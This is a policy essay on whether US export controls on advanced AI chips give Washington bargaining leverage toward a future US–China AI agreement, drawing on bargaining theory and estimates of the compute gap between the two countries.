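# Export controls as bargaining leverage for a future US–China AI agreement

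## The controls, the hoped-for agreement and the argument between them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the equipment that makes them. US officials have defended these export controls mainly on military grounds. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI itself also support the controls, because they think the two countries may one day need an agreement to slow or limit AI and that the controls give the United States leverage over its terms. Leverage here means the ability to get better terms by changing what the other party gets if there is no deal, or by offering something it wants. Others who share the worry about AI think the controls make such an agreement less likely.

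### Why chips are the point of control

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting those numbers against huge amounts of text, images and other data, and the finished model does another long run of arithmetic for each answer. Compute is the processing power that does this work. Ordinary processors are too slow, so developers use graphics processing units and similar chips, which do thousands of small calculations at once, and link many thousands of them in data centres. Data and algorithms matter as well, and a better algorithm can get the same result from fewer chips. But anyone can copy software across a border at almost no cost, while leading AI chips are physical objects that only a handful of firms know how to make.

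A few companies based in the United States or its allies dominate four parts of the AI chip supply chain. American firms, above all Nvidia and AMD, design most of the leading AI chips on the open market. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to project patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of these machines. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Almost all of this memory comes from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron.

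All four stages use American tools and software, and Washington claims jurisdiction over many foreign goods that depend on them. According to *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal commentary on the 2022 measures, every high-end chip in the world had some direct or indirect link to the United States when the first rules came out, and China had no substitutes of equal quality. In practice, allies still have a say. In December 2024 Washington exempted Japan and the Netherlands from parts of a new rule on chipmaking tools and expected both to announce their own controls in return, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore control some of the restrictions that the United States might offer to lift in a bargain with China.

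### The controls from 2022 to 2026

Before 2022, Washington blocked sales to China of chips for military use, as well as sales that would erode an American advantage in technologies with military applications, according to *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) from the think tank CNAS. It considered a lead of a couple of generations enough. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, dropped that standard on President Biden's behalf and said the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also cited the technology restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries".

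Although that last phrase can sound like bargaining, Sullivan was describing denial, which means withholding a technology to keep a rival weaker, whatever the rival does. Coercion means imposing or threatening a cost that the sender will lift or withhold if the target complies, and Sullivan named nothing that Russia or China could do to end the costs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued the main rules on 7 October 2022. The rules, summarised in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), required exporters to get a licence to send China high-performance AI chips or parts for supercomputers. Exporters also needed a licence to supply factories in China making logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, or memory chips past set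 thresholds. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. Americans also needed a licence to help factories making these chips. BIS cited concerns about weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning, autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

One part of the package was conditional. If a foreign government kept American officials from checking who was really using a shipment, BIS would put the buyer on a warning list after 60 days, and after another 60 could start moving it to the Entity List, whose members need special permission to buy American technology. BIS took nine firms off the warning list the same day because they had met its requirements. So compliance could bring relief, meaning a loosening of controls in exchange for some restraint or concession, but BIS wanted an inspection visit in return.

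Critics raised two objections almost at once. A ban on Nvidia and AMD's best chips had become public on 1 September, and critics soon predicted that the lost revenue would go to Chinese chip designers who had never had enough customers to improve. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, lays out that reasoning. By December, CNAS was asking in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) whether the administration had squandered future leverage over China's AI by acting when it did. The idea of the controls as a bargaining asset therefore came from outside the government and is nearly as old as the controls themselves.

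The US spent most of the next three years closing gaps in the controls. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rules by making chips for China that calculated as fast as before but had slower links between chips, which put them below the limit. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) removed link speed from the test and added a threshold for performance density, or performance relative to the size of the chip. It also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country. BIS again gave military advantage and human rights as its reasons. In the same package, it asked for public comment on the risks of remote access, in which customers rent computing power from cloud providers' data centres abroad instead of importing chips, but it didn't act on the responses until three years later.

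In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking tool, and added 140 names to the Entity List. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives two main objectives: slowing China's development of AI that could change warfare, and impairing the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese semiconductor industry. The second is a problem for anyone who hopes to bargain with the controls later, because coercion needs an assurance, a promise that the pressure will end if the target complies. China's self-reliance programme, its effort to replace foreign chips and tools with its own, has no end date, so a policy of impeding it has no obvious stopping point. It is hard to see what China could do to satisfy that objective, short of giving up its chip industry.

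The most ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never took effect in practice. It would have put the whole world under a licensing system and capped the total processing performance (TPP) that many countries could import. A chip's TPP is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS describes building secure ecosystems for the "responsible diffusion" of AI and promises a public dashboard of each country's allocation. A compute treaty would need roughly this kind of accounting, but BIS designed it to manage sales to third countries, with China shut out. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

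In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a chip far more powerful than any the earlier rules allowed. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips under 21,000 TPP. That limit includes the H200, at about 15,800, but excludes the flagship of Nvidia's next generation. Sales to China must not delay any American order, and shipments of a given chip cannot exceed half of what American customers receive. The buyer must screen its remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes a parallel 25 percent duty on certain chip imports.

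The official reason was as much commercial as military. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes the under secretary in charge as saying that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The revision loosened the controls, which is what supporters of the leverage argument hope to offer in a trade, but none of its conditions required the Chinese government to restrain its AI development.

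### The rule of November 2026

Ten months later, BIS tightened the controls again. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and has four parts.

The first deals with rented compute. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced American AI chips if it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, counted across data centres that operate as one. That is roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster for a company that trains leading models. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have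 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. Companies with American parents are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files reports. The rule gives chip factories and packagers fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a designer in a restricted country is not a data-centre AI chip. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

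BIS justified these controls by citing the military and intelligence uses of advanced models, including weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, an unusual arrangement for a Commerce regulation. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race".

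Officials justified the controls at these stages by citing China's military, human rights, the American lead and, in 2026, American industry. They did not give a later agreement on AI as a purpose at any stage. The new rule still leaves room for bargaining, intentionally or not, because BIS will judge applications for remote access case by case. An administration could therefore grant more or less access without rewriting the regulation.

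### What kind of agreement

People who discuss a US–China AI agreement have quite different agreements in mind, and export controls matter much more to some of these than to others.

The most modest agreement would be an incident hotline, a direct channel through which one government could warn the other that an AI system had escaped control, or deny responsibility for an ongoing cyberattack. It would require almost nothing from either side and no inspectors. If Beijing and Washington both want a hotline, the US has little need to use chip controls as leverage to get one.

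Shared red lines would commit both governments not to build or use AI in certain ways. President Biden and President Xi came close to one in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other red lines could prohibit AI systems that help with biological weapons or copy themselves without permission. These promises would range from easy to nearly impossible to check, but a government can make most of them without falling behind.

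Mutual pacing is more demanding. It means that both governments deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They could, for instance, cap the size of training runs or the number of new chips put into service each year. Each would give up something it considers valuable and would suspect the other of cheating.

A verified halt, the most far-reaching kind of agreement, would ban training above a fixed level and use inspections to check compliance. Inspectors would need to know where the large stocks of chips are, perhaps through location verification, which uses technical means to confirm where a chip is after its sale. The two sides would also have to decide the level at which each must stop. If both stopped at their current levels, the United States would stay ahead. A common ceiling would let China catch up, which American politicians may find harder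 to accept the larger the US lead has become. Some critics of the controls doubt that Beijing would ever agree to stop while behind, because catching up with foreign powers is central to the Chinese government's account of its own history.

The leverage argument is really about pacing and halts. These are the agreements for which China might need a push.

### The dispute

A 2026 exchange between a person who works on export control policy and a critic of the controls illustrates the disagreement. Both people took seriously the idea of a cooperative pause in AI development.

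The policy worker argued that Beijing will agree to a mutual pause only if the alternative is a race it expects to lose. If China got equal compute first, it would have every reason to keep going. The policy worker said that states wait for a treaty before they disarm, and that selling chips now would give up the main American advantage in exchange for nothing. The policy worker added that the diplomatic damage from the controls has already been done, and that it is normal to refuse a strategic rival technology with military uses, as the United States does with fighter jets and rocket parts.

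The critic agreed that chip controls would be a sensible source of pressure if China were rushing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and the United States were pressing for a joint pause. But the Biden administration had no pause in mind when it imposed the controls, and the Trump administration has been even keener on rapid development. The critic accepted that a later government might use the leverage, but argued that a deal also requires trust, which the two countries lack. The United States would have plenty of leverage over China without chip controls, so adding more at the expense of trust leaves the two sides further from agreement. The critic saw advanced chips as more like oil or steel than fighter jets, because they have military uses but a whole economy runs on them, and considered cutting off a country's supply a hostile act.

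The official record supports the critic on motive, but it is less clear how much motive matters. A president can bargain with a restriction that a predecessor imposed for another reason, and the controls reduce China's supply of chips just as much even though the officials who imposed them were thinking about missiles. Motive does affect whether Beijing would believe an offer. Chinese officials have heard Washington talk since 2022 about keeping the largest possible lead, and they would have to reconcile that with a promise to relax the controls in return for restraint.

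A related argument for the controls does not depend on an agreement with China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, attributes it to the AI company Anthropic and to many American technology hawks. They expect AI that builds its own successors to arrive soon and to be dangerous enough to justify limits on the pace of development, but they think the United States can accept slowing its own companies only if controls slow China too. If they are right, the controls could allow more time for safety work even if Beijing never negotiated. The opposing camp, whose best-known figure is Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, argues that the United States keeps its leverage by continuing to sell, because China then stays dependent on American compute instead of building its own.

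The argument that the controls help to bring about an agreement can be written as five premises.

1. **The controls keep a large compute gap open.** The compute gap is the ratio of the computing power available to US firms to that available to Chinese firms. For all chips in use, Rhodium Group puts it at between 6 and 12 to 1 in 2027, depending on policy. Smuggling, remote access, licensed sales and China's own factories could all narrow it.

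2. **The gap makes China prefer a deal to racing on.** A party's fallback is what it can expect if no agreement is reached. China's would have to look worse to its leaders than a pact that might leave them in second place, and they would have to see this while there was still time to negotiate.

3. **Washington would trade relief for restraint, and Beijing would believe it.** An American government would have to want limits on AI, including on its own companies, and be willing to give up part of its lead to get them. It would also have to persuade China that the next president or Congress would not simply bring the controls back.

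4. **The controls build machinery that a treaty could use for verification.** Licence records, customer checks and laboratory tests already tell American officials something about where chips go and what they can do. This premise could hold even if the compute gap never moved Beijing at all, but inspectors under a treaty would have to look inside American data centres as well as Chinese ones.

5. **Hardening and counter-leverage do not cancel the gains.** Hardening is a rise in the target's unwillingness to agree that the pressure itself causes. Counter-leverage is what the target can withhold in return, which in China's case means above all rare earths, the metals that go into magnets, motors and weapons. Supporters need the benefits of the controls to exceed both, and the balance may look different for a hotline than for a halt.

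## What leverage is, and how it differs from being ahead

A country can be far ahead in AI and still have little leverage over its rival. Strength matters in a negotiation only through its effect on the two sides' fallbacks, meaning what each would get without a deal. Standard bargaining theory makes this precise enough to work through with numbers.

### Fallbacks and the room for a deal

The theory begins with *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which measures each side's gain relative to the outcome without cooperation. Nash asked what two equally skilled and fully informed bargainers would agree on, and set three conditions. They would never settle for one deal if another was better for both. If they would choose a deal from a long list, they would still choose it from a shorter list that contained it. And if their positions were symmetric, they would gain equally. Nash proved that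 bargainers who meet these conditions would choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. When they can pay each other in money or something like it, this deal gives both the same profit.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no agreement. He doubted that logic alone could determine where in that range they end up, and argued that tactics do. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, but makes a binding bet that will cost him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. If the seller can see the bet, the seller's best choice is to take $16,000. So an even split is a useful benchmark, but it doesn't predict outcomes well.

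*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) applied the same idea to states. Suppose two states dispute $100. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything, so it is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Both should therefore prefer any peaceful split from $31/$69 to $69/$31. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both should prefer a peaceful deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. A change in the odds shifts this range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it grows only when fighting becomes more expensive for at least one side.

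The same reasoning applies to an AI race, even though it is not a war. The United States gains leverage over China by making China's fallback worse or by adding something to the deal that China wants. It can also get better terms by improving its own fallback, which is closer to simply being ahead.

### A worked example

Suppose an agreement to slow AI development would be worth 100 in total to the two governments, counting everything they value in it, such as a lower risk of disaster, money saved and trade restored. The numbers are invented and only show how a change in one part affects the others.

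Without export controls, each side's fallback is to keep racing, which would get it 35. China will refuse any share below 35, and the United States will refuse any deal that gives China more than 65. That leaves 30 of the 100 to bargain over. An even split of that surplus gives each side 15 on top of its fallback, so China gets 50. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, gives the same result. Gains of 15 and 15 multiply to 225, while a 55–45 split, with gains of 20 and 10, gives 200.

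Under the controls, China has fewer chips, and its fallback drops to 15. The United States expects to do better in the race, so its fallback rises to 45. China's share can now lie between 15 and 55, and an even split of the surplus gives it 35, which is 15 points less than it would get without the controls. The fall in China's own fallback accounts for 10 of those points, and the rise in the American fallback accounts for the other 5.

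| Situation | US fallback | China's fallback | Room for a deal | Range of China's share | China's share at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 35 | 35 | 30 | 35 to 65 | 50 |
| Controls | 45 | 15 | 40 | 15 to 55 | 35 |
| Controls, with equal gain and loss | 55 | 15 | 30 | 15 to 45 | 30 |
| Dominant American lead | 80 | 15 | 5 | 15 to 20 | 17.5 |

The terms of the deal depend on the difference between the two fallbacks, and the room for a deal depends on their sum. The controls increase the room from 30 to 40 only because they lower China's fallback by 20 and raise the United States' by 10. If they raised the United States' fallback by 20 as well, the room would stay at 30 and China would get a worse deal. Supporters of the leverage argument usually claim that controls make an agreement more likely, which is different from getting Washington better terms. An American official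 who counts every Chinese loss as an equal American gain is describing the third row of the table, where the controls don't make an agreement more likely.

In theory, two rational governments can reach a deal if there is any room for one, but in practice a small room disappears easily. If inspections and exposed secrets reduce the combined value of a deal by 10, a room of 40 shrinks to 30, while a room of 5 is gone. Mistaken beliefs can also eliminate the room. In Fearon's example, if each state is sure it would win, each values fighting at $80, so no division of $100 satisfies both. Similarly, China's true fallback might be 15, but if its leaders believe that their own chip industry will raise it to 60, they will reject any offer from a United States with a fallback of 45, which can offer at most 55.

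The two sides can't easily resolve this by talking, because each has a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing for tighter controls, reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage a serious constraint, while the Chinese claims that the controls are futile come mainly from officials and state media. Anthropic suspects the officials of trying to influence Washington. That would fit Fearon's account, but Anthropic wants the controls and so has its own reasons to believe they hurt.

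### Why a dominant leader may not sign

The last row of the table shows what happens if the American lead becomes overwhelming. With a fallback of 80, the United States gains only 2.5 from an evenly split deal. It would have to accept limits on its companies, foreign inspectors and a fight in Congress for that small gain. China's position is as weak as before and it would still like a deal, but the United States has little reason to make one. As Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, "With enough military force a country may not need to bargain."

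Some American opponents of an agreement already reason this way. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, contends that China strongly favours arms control on AI, partly because it intends to cheat and partly because it knows it is behind (NIPP 2026). The second reason fits the model's prediction that a follower will favour limits when they would bind the leader. It also gives the leader reason to be suspicious of those limits.

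Fear of AI itself could change the leader's mind. If both governments came to think an unrestrained race was dangerous enough to lower each side's fallback by 10, the room for a deal would grow by 20, twice what the controls add. If the dominant leader in the last row thought the added danger of racing on lowered its fallback by 30, from 80 to 50, the room would recover to 35. So the leverage argument works only if the American government is both ahead and afraid of what it is building, and export controls can supply only the lead.

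### Four things that people call leverage

**Superiority** means having more chips, better models or more money than the other side. Schelling thought the phrase "bargaining power" was misleading because it suggests that such strengths always help. A man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10, he wrote, is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A government too weak to collect taxes may receive aid that a capable one would not. A lead in AI becomes leverage only if it leaves China worse off without a deal, and only if a deal would improve matters. If China's leaders mainly wanted AI for factories and hospitals, and last year's models were good enough, the United States could be two years ahead without making China much worse off in the absence of a deal.

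Unlike coercion, **denial** gives the rival no way to end the pressure by complying. Truman used coercion in June 1945, after French troops under de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, intending to annex it. He told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. According to Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, this worked because the French depended completely on those supplies. The French also knew exactly what Truman wanted and that the supplies would resume when they did it.

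The same restriction can serve denial or coercion. Schelling gives the example of jail. If the point is to confine criminals, the authorities succeed by locking up many of them, but if it is to frighten people into obeying the law, they succeed if they need to lock up few. Likewise, an official practising denial would count the chips that never reached China, while one practising coercion would look for a change in Chinese policy and might welcome selling more chips than before. To turn the present controls into coercion, a later administration would have to attach a demand and a promise to them.

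Coercion also requires that the sender care more about the target's behaviour than about the target's losses. If hurting China were an end in itself, Washington would have no reason to lift the controls in exchange for any concession. This restates the condition from the worked example that China must gain more from relief than the United States loses by granting it.

**Breathing room** is a lead large enough for the leader to slow down alone, without anyone else's consent. A company with a 12-month lead could hold back a new model for six months of safety work and still be six months ahead, if its rival did not speed up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI companies must now adopt pacing. Anthropic's paper argues that a lead matters for this because, in a neck-and-neck race, firms would feel pressure to release models before taking prudent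 precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

Anthropic also expects a lead of 12 to 24 months to help American efforts to engage China on safety. This benefit partly competes with using the lead to buy time for a slowdown. Each month the United States spends slowing down on its own lets China catch up by a month, which improves China's fallback if there is no deal. The option of slowing down alone also improves the United States' fallback, because it makes going without a deal more comfortable. Buying time could still be the better use of a lead, particularly if no agreement is in reach. But evidence that the lead buys time does not show that it would persuade Beijing to negotiate.

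**A bargaining chip** is something a government builds or imposes mainly to give it up. It is a real source of leverage, and the best one for making a deal easy to reach. Suppose a restriction leaves China 20 worse off and does nothing for the United States. The fallbacks are then 35 for the United States and 15 for China, the room for a deal is 50, and an even split gives China 40. Compared with the controls in the worked example, the United States gets slightly worse terms, but a deal is easier to reach because Washington loses nothing by lifting the restriction.

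In the nearest recent case, the trade conflict of 2025, the United States and China rapidly escalated their trade and technology restrictions and then negotiated to roll them back (Just Security, *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack*, 2026). The chip controls are harder to trade away, because many of their supporters want them for their own sake and would see relief as a loss. A restriction that the United States gains nothing from keeping would be easier to trade away, but China may suspect that the United States will drop it even without a deal.

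### Three hard cases

A control that Washington will never lift makes China worse off without giving it any further reason to agree. If the control costs China 20 and brings the United States 10 whether or not they sign, the deal is worth 90 in total instead of 100. Subtracting the fallbacks of 45 and 15 leaves room of 30, the same as before the control, and China still gains 15 by signing. Schelling's general principle is that "any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances", because a threat is supposed to give the other side a choice.

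The agreement might get around this by reducing the harm that the control does, even if the control stays. McGuire, a former National Security Council official who led policy on AI and China under Biden, proposes something like this in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He wants to tighten export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24, and he calls this leverage, but he would keep the controls themselves out of the talks. He expects that China would sign to get even modest limits on American models, which it would by then regard as a profound threat. A lead in chips would hurt China less if the United States promised not to use all of it. But Washington would then be offering its own restraint instead of relief from the controls. McGuire's plan would also first greatly improve Washington's position without a deal, which makes it the plan most exposed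 to the problem that a leader may no longer need one.

A commitment to keep the controls can strengthen or undermine the American bargaining position, depending on its terms. Schelling pointed out that American negotiators are harder to pressure when Congress has visibly limited what they can concede. A law that forbade the president to relax the controls without a Chinese concession would have that effect. If the law forbade relaxing them at all, the president would have nothing to offer. Even if the law allowed relief, China might not believe the offer, since its credibility depends on American politics as much as on the text of a deal.

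The second hard case is a control on something the target no longer wants. If China can make equally good chips at the same price, the control does it no harm, its fallback returns to 35, and an offer to lift the control is worthless. The case is less clear if Chinese firms still want the chips but their government has told them to buy domestic ones. The shortage still hurts China, so its fallback remains low, but Washington can't relieve the shortage by permitting sales that Beijing won't allow. Washington might have to offer chipmaking tools or memory instead. Leverage therefore has to be judged item by item, since China may stop needing some restricted products years before others.

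In the third case, the sender has not yet carried out its threat. Nash's original model excluded such threats because it assumed that neither party could affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. If China were buying American chips freely but believed that Washington would stop the sales if negotiations failed, its fallback would already be 15, and the United States would have leverage without anyone having to suffer. Schelling thought that the power to hurt works best "when held in reserve".

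Jensen Huang's argument for continued sales makes some sense on these grounds, since a customer who depends on American chips has more to fear from losing access to them. But the chips already sold stay in China when sales stop, so the longer the United States waits to use the threat of a cutoff, the more computing power China would have to withstand one. Washington also can't threaten to impose controls that are already in force. It can only offer to relax them or threaten to tighten them.

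A threat aimed at pacing would also be harder to carry out successfully than a deterrent threat. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which tells the other side not to start something, from compellence, which tells it to do something or to stop what it is already doing. A pacing threat would be compellence, because China is already developing AI as fast as it can and the agreement would ask it to change course. A country that deters can wait, but one that compels has to act first, say how much compliance is enough, and stop once it gets it. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (Pauly and Weiss, 2025) puts the historical success rate of compellence at only 35 percent, though that figure is about international crises and is at best a rough guide to export controls.

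### Leverage that fades

Controls weaken as the target builds substitutes or finds other suppliers. Suppose China's fallback rises steadily from 15 to 35 over four years, while the American fallback drops steadily from 45 to 35. If the two sides split the gains from a deal evenly, the United States would get 65 by signing now, 57.5 after two years and 50 after four. Those gains would also shrink, from 40 to 30. An American government that wanted an agreement would therefore do better to ask for one early.

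China has the opposite incentive, although waiting means giving up benefits in the meantime. If the figures are yearly benefits, China gets 35 a year by signing at once. If it holds out for two years, it gets only its fallback, 15 in the first year and 20 in the second, and so gives up a total of 35. It then signs for 42.5 a year, and the extra 7.5 a year takes almost five years to make up for that loss. A government that expected the AI competition to last for decades would hold out, while one that expected a winner within six years should sign now. An early deal is therefore more attractive to Beijing if it expects very powerful AI soon, even when the controls are weakening.

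A deal could remove China's reason to wait by improving its terms on a schedule, from 35 in the first year to 42.5 in the third and 50 in the fifth, to match what it could get by holding out. Fearon asks why a rising state, which doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak, doesn't similarly offer a declining state enough concessions, now and later, to satisfy it. His answer is that the rising state may be unable to bind itself. Once it is strong, it will want to reopen the bargain, and its rival knows this. Powell (2006) finds that bargaining can break down for this reason when a large shift in power happens quickly. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* likewise identifies shifting power as one of the conditions under which states need assurances as well as threats to avoid war. If China were catching up, then, it and Washington would each have to reassure the other about their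 future conduct.

A deadline can counter the incentive to wait. Schelling considered one essential to compellence, because a target given too little time cannot comply and one given too much doesn't need to. He compared slow pressure to a landlord who turns off the water and electricity and lets the tenant decide when to leave. That works if the tenant has no other source of water. Pressure can also last so long that it exhausts the sender or leaves the target with nothing more to lose. The American controls come with no demand and no deadline, so China can work on its substitutes without having to make a choice by a particular date.

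All of this assumes that the American advantage is shrinking. Anthropic expects an early lead to compound, because more compute lets companies run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI systems then help to build their successors. If so, China should hurry to sign, and the United States would get better terms by waiting, until its fallback became so good that it no longer wanted a deal. The actual trend in the compute gap doesn't by itself determine which side will hurry, because each government acts on its own forecast. If Washington expects its lead to compound and Beijing expects to catch up, both will expect better terms later, and neither will hurry to negotiate.

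## How large the compute gap is and how long it may last

Estimates of the US compute advantage over China in 2026 range from about 6:1 to about 50:1. They differ mostly because they count different things, so people on either side of the argument can easily find one that supports their view.

### Why the estimates differ

McGuire expects China to produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, a gap of 50 to 1. Rhodium Group estimates the gap at about 6 to 1. The figures differ because McGuire counts one year's chip production, while Rhodium compares all the compute installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including imported chips, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. If a Chinese lab rents Nvidia processors in Malaysia, Rhodium adds them to China's total, while McGuire counts them as American production. McGuire's figure is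 more useful for judging what China would have if every foreign source closed, while Rhodium's better reflects what Chinese labs can do today.

Most analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing performance of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation, expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million more powerful chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent within Epoch's margin of error. The comparison leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips, as well as those of smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese production in 2026 will be 1 to 2 percent of all American production, which is close to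 McGuire's figure.

Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Those numbers match the deliberately high case in McGuire's earlier *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire's central case was under 3 percent in 2026, falling to 1 percent in 2027, so Anthropic's figures are, if anything, generous to China.

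Estimates of the compute Chinese firms can use are much higher. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a later IFP report, says they have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents now and will have 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 percent of it on American-designed chips. An earlier count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and cloud rentals to reach 2.7 million, about an eighth of the world's total. A colleague at ChinaTalk estimated 2.8 million from the demand side. The agreement between the two ChinaTalk figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second came out a day after the first and involved a good deal of guessing.

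Customs records show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That ratio of roughly 7 to 1 excludes any compute Chinese firms rent in other countries.

### What holds back Chinese production

Huawei's immediate problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch expects it to make in 2026, about 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 would use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 would use freshly smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 would use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Chinese firms bought more than ten million foreign memory stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch expects that stock to run out this year.

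Using only Chinese memory, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch breaks this gap into memory supply and computing power per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which multiply to a gap of nearly 200 to 1. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage shrinks to 11 times because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the overall gap narrows only to about 100 to 1.

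That second advantage comes largely from manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next generation of chips. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Epoch doubts that Chinese firms will have their own before 2030. Huawei can make up some of the difference with bigger packages that hold more silicon, but Nvidia is enlarging its packages too.

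Epoch also tried assumptions that favour China. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, a trade worth more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's. If China's memory industry grew much faster than analysts expect, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still make about seven times as much even if its production stopped growing in 2028.

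Some signs suggest that Huawei is doing better than this. It expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, although Chinese factories can barely keep up with the orders. ServerNews reports that Huawei has also said its next training chip will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. The earlier design will help only to the extent that Huawei can get enough memory for the chips.

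Comparisons of raw processing power overstate Huawei's competitiveness because its software is years behind Nvidia's. The Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. However, Huawei's chips compare better on memory bandwidth, which often matters more than processing power when a trained model is answering users. By that measure, Epoch estimates that Huawei's output of chips with Chinese-made memory will equal 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

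### Smuggled and rented chips

Foreign chips fill much of the difference between what China makes and what its labs use. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute at the time.

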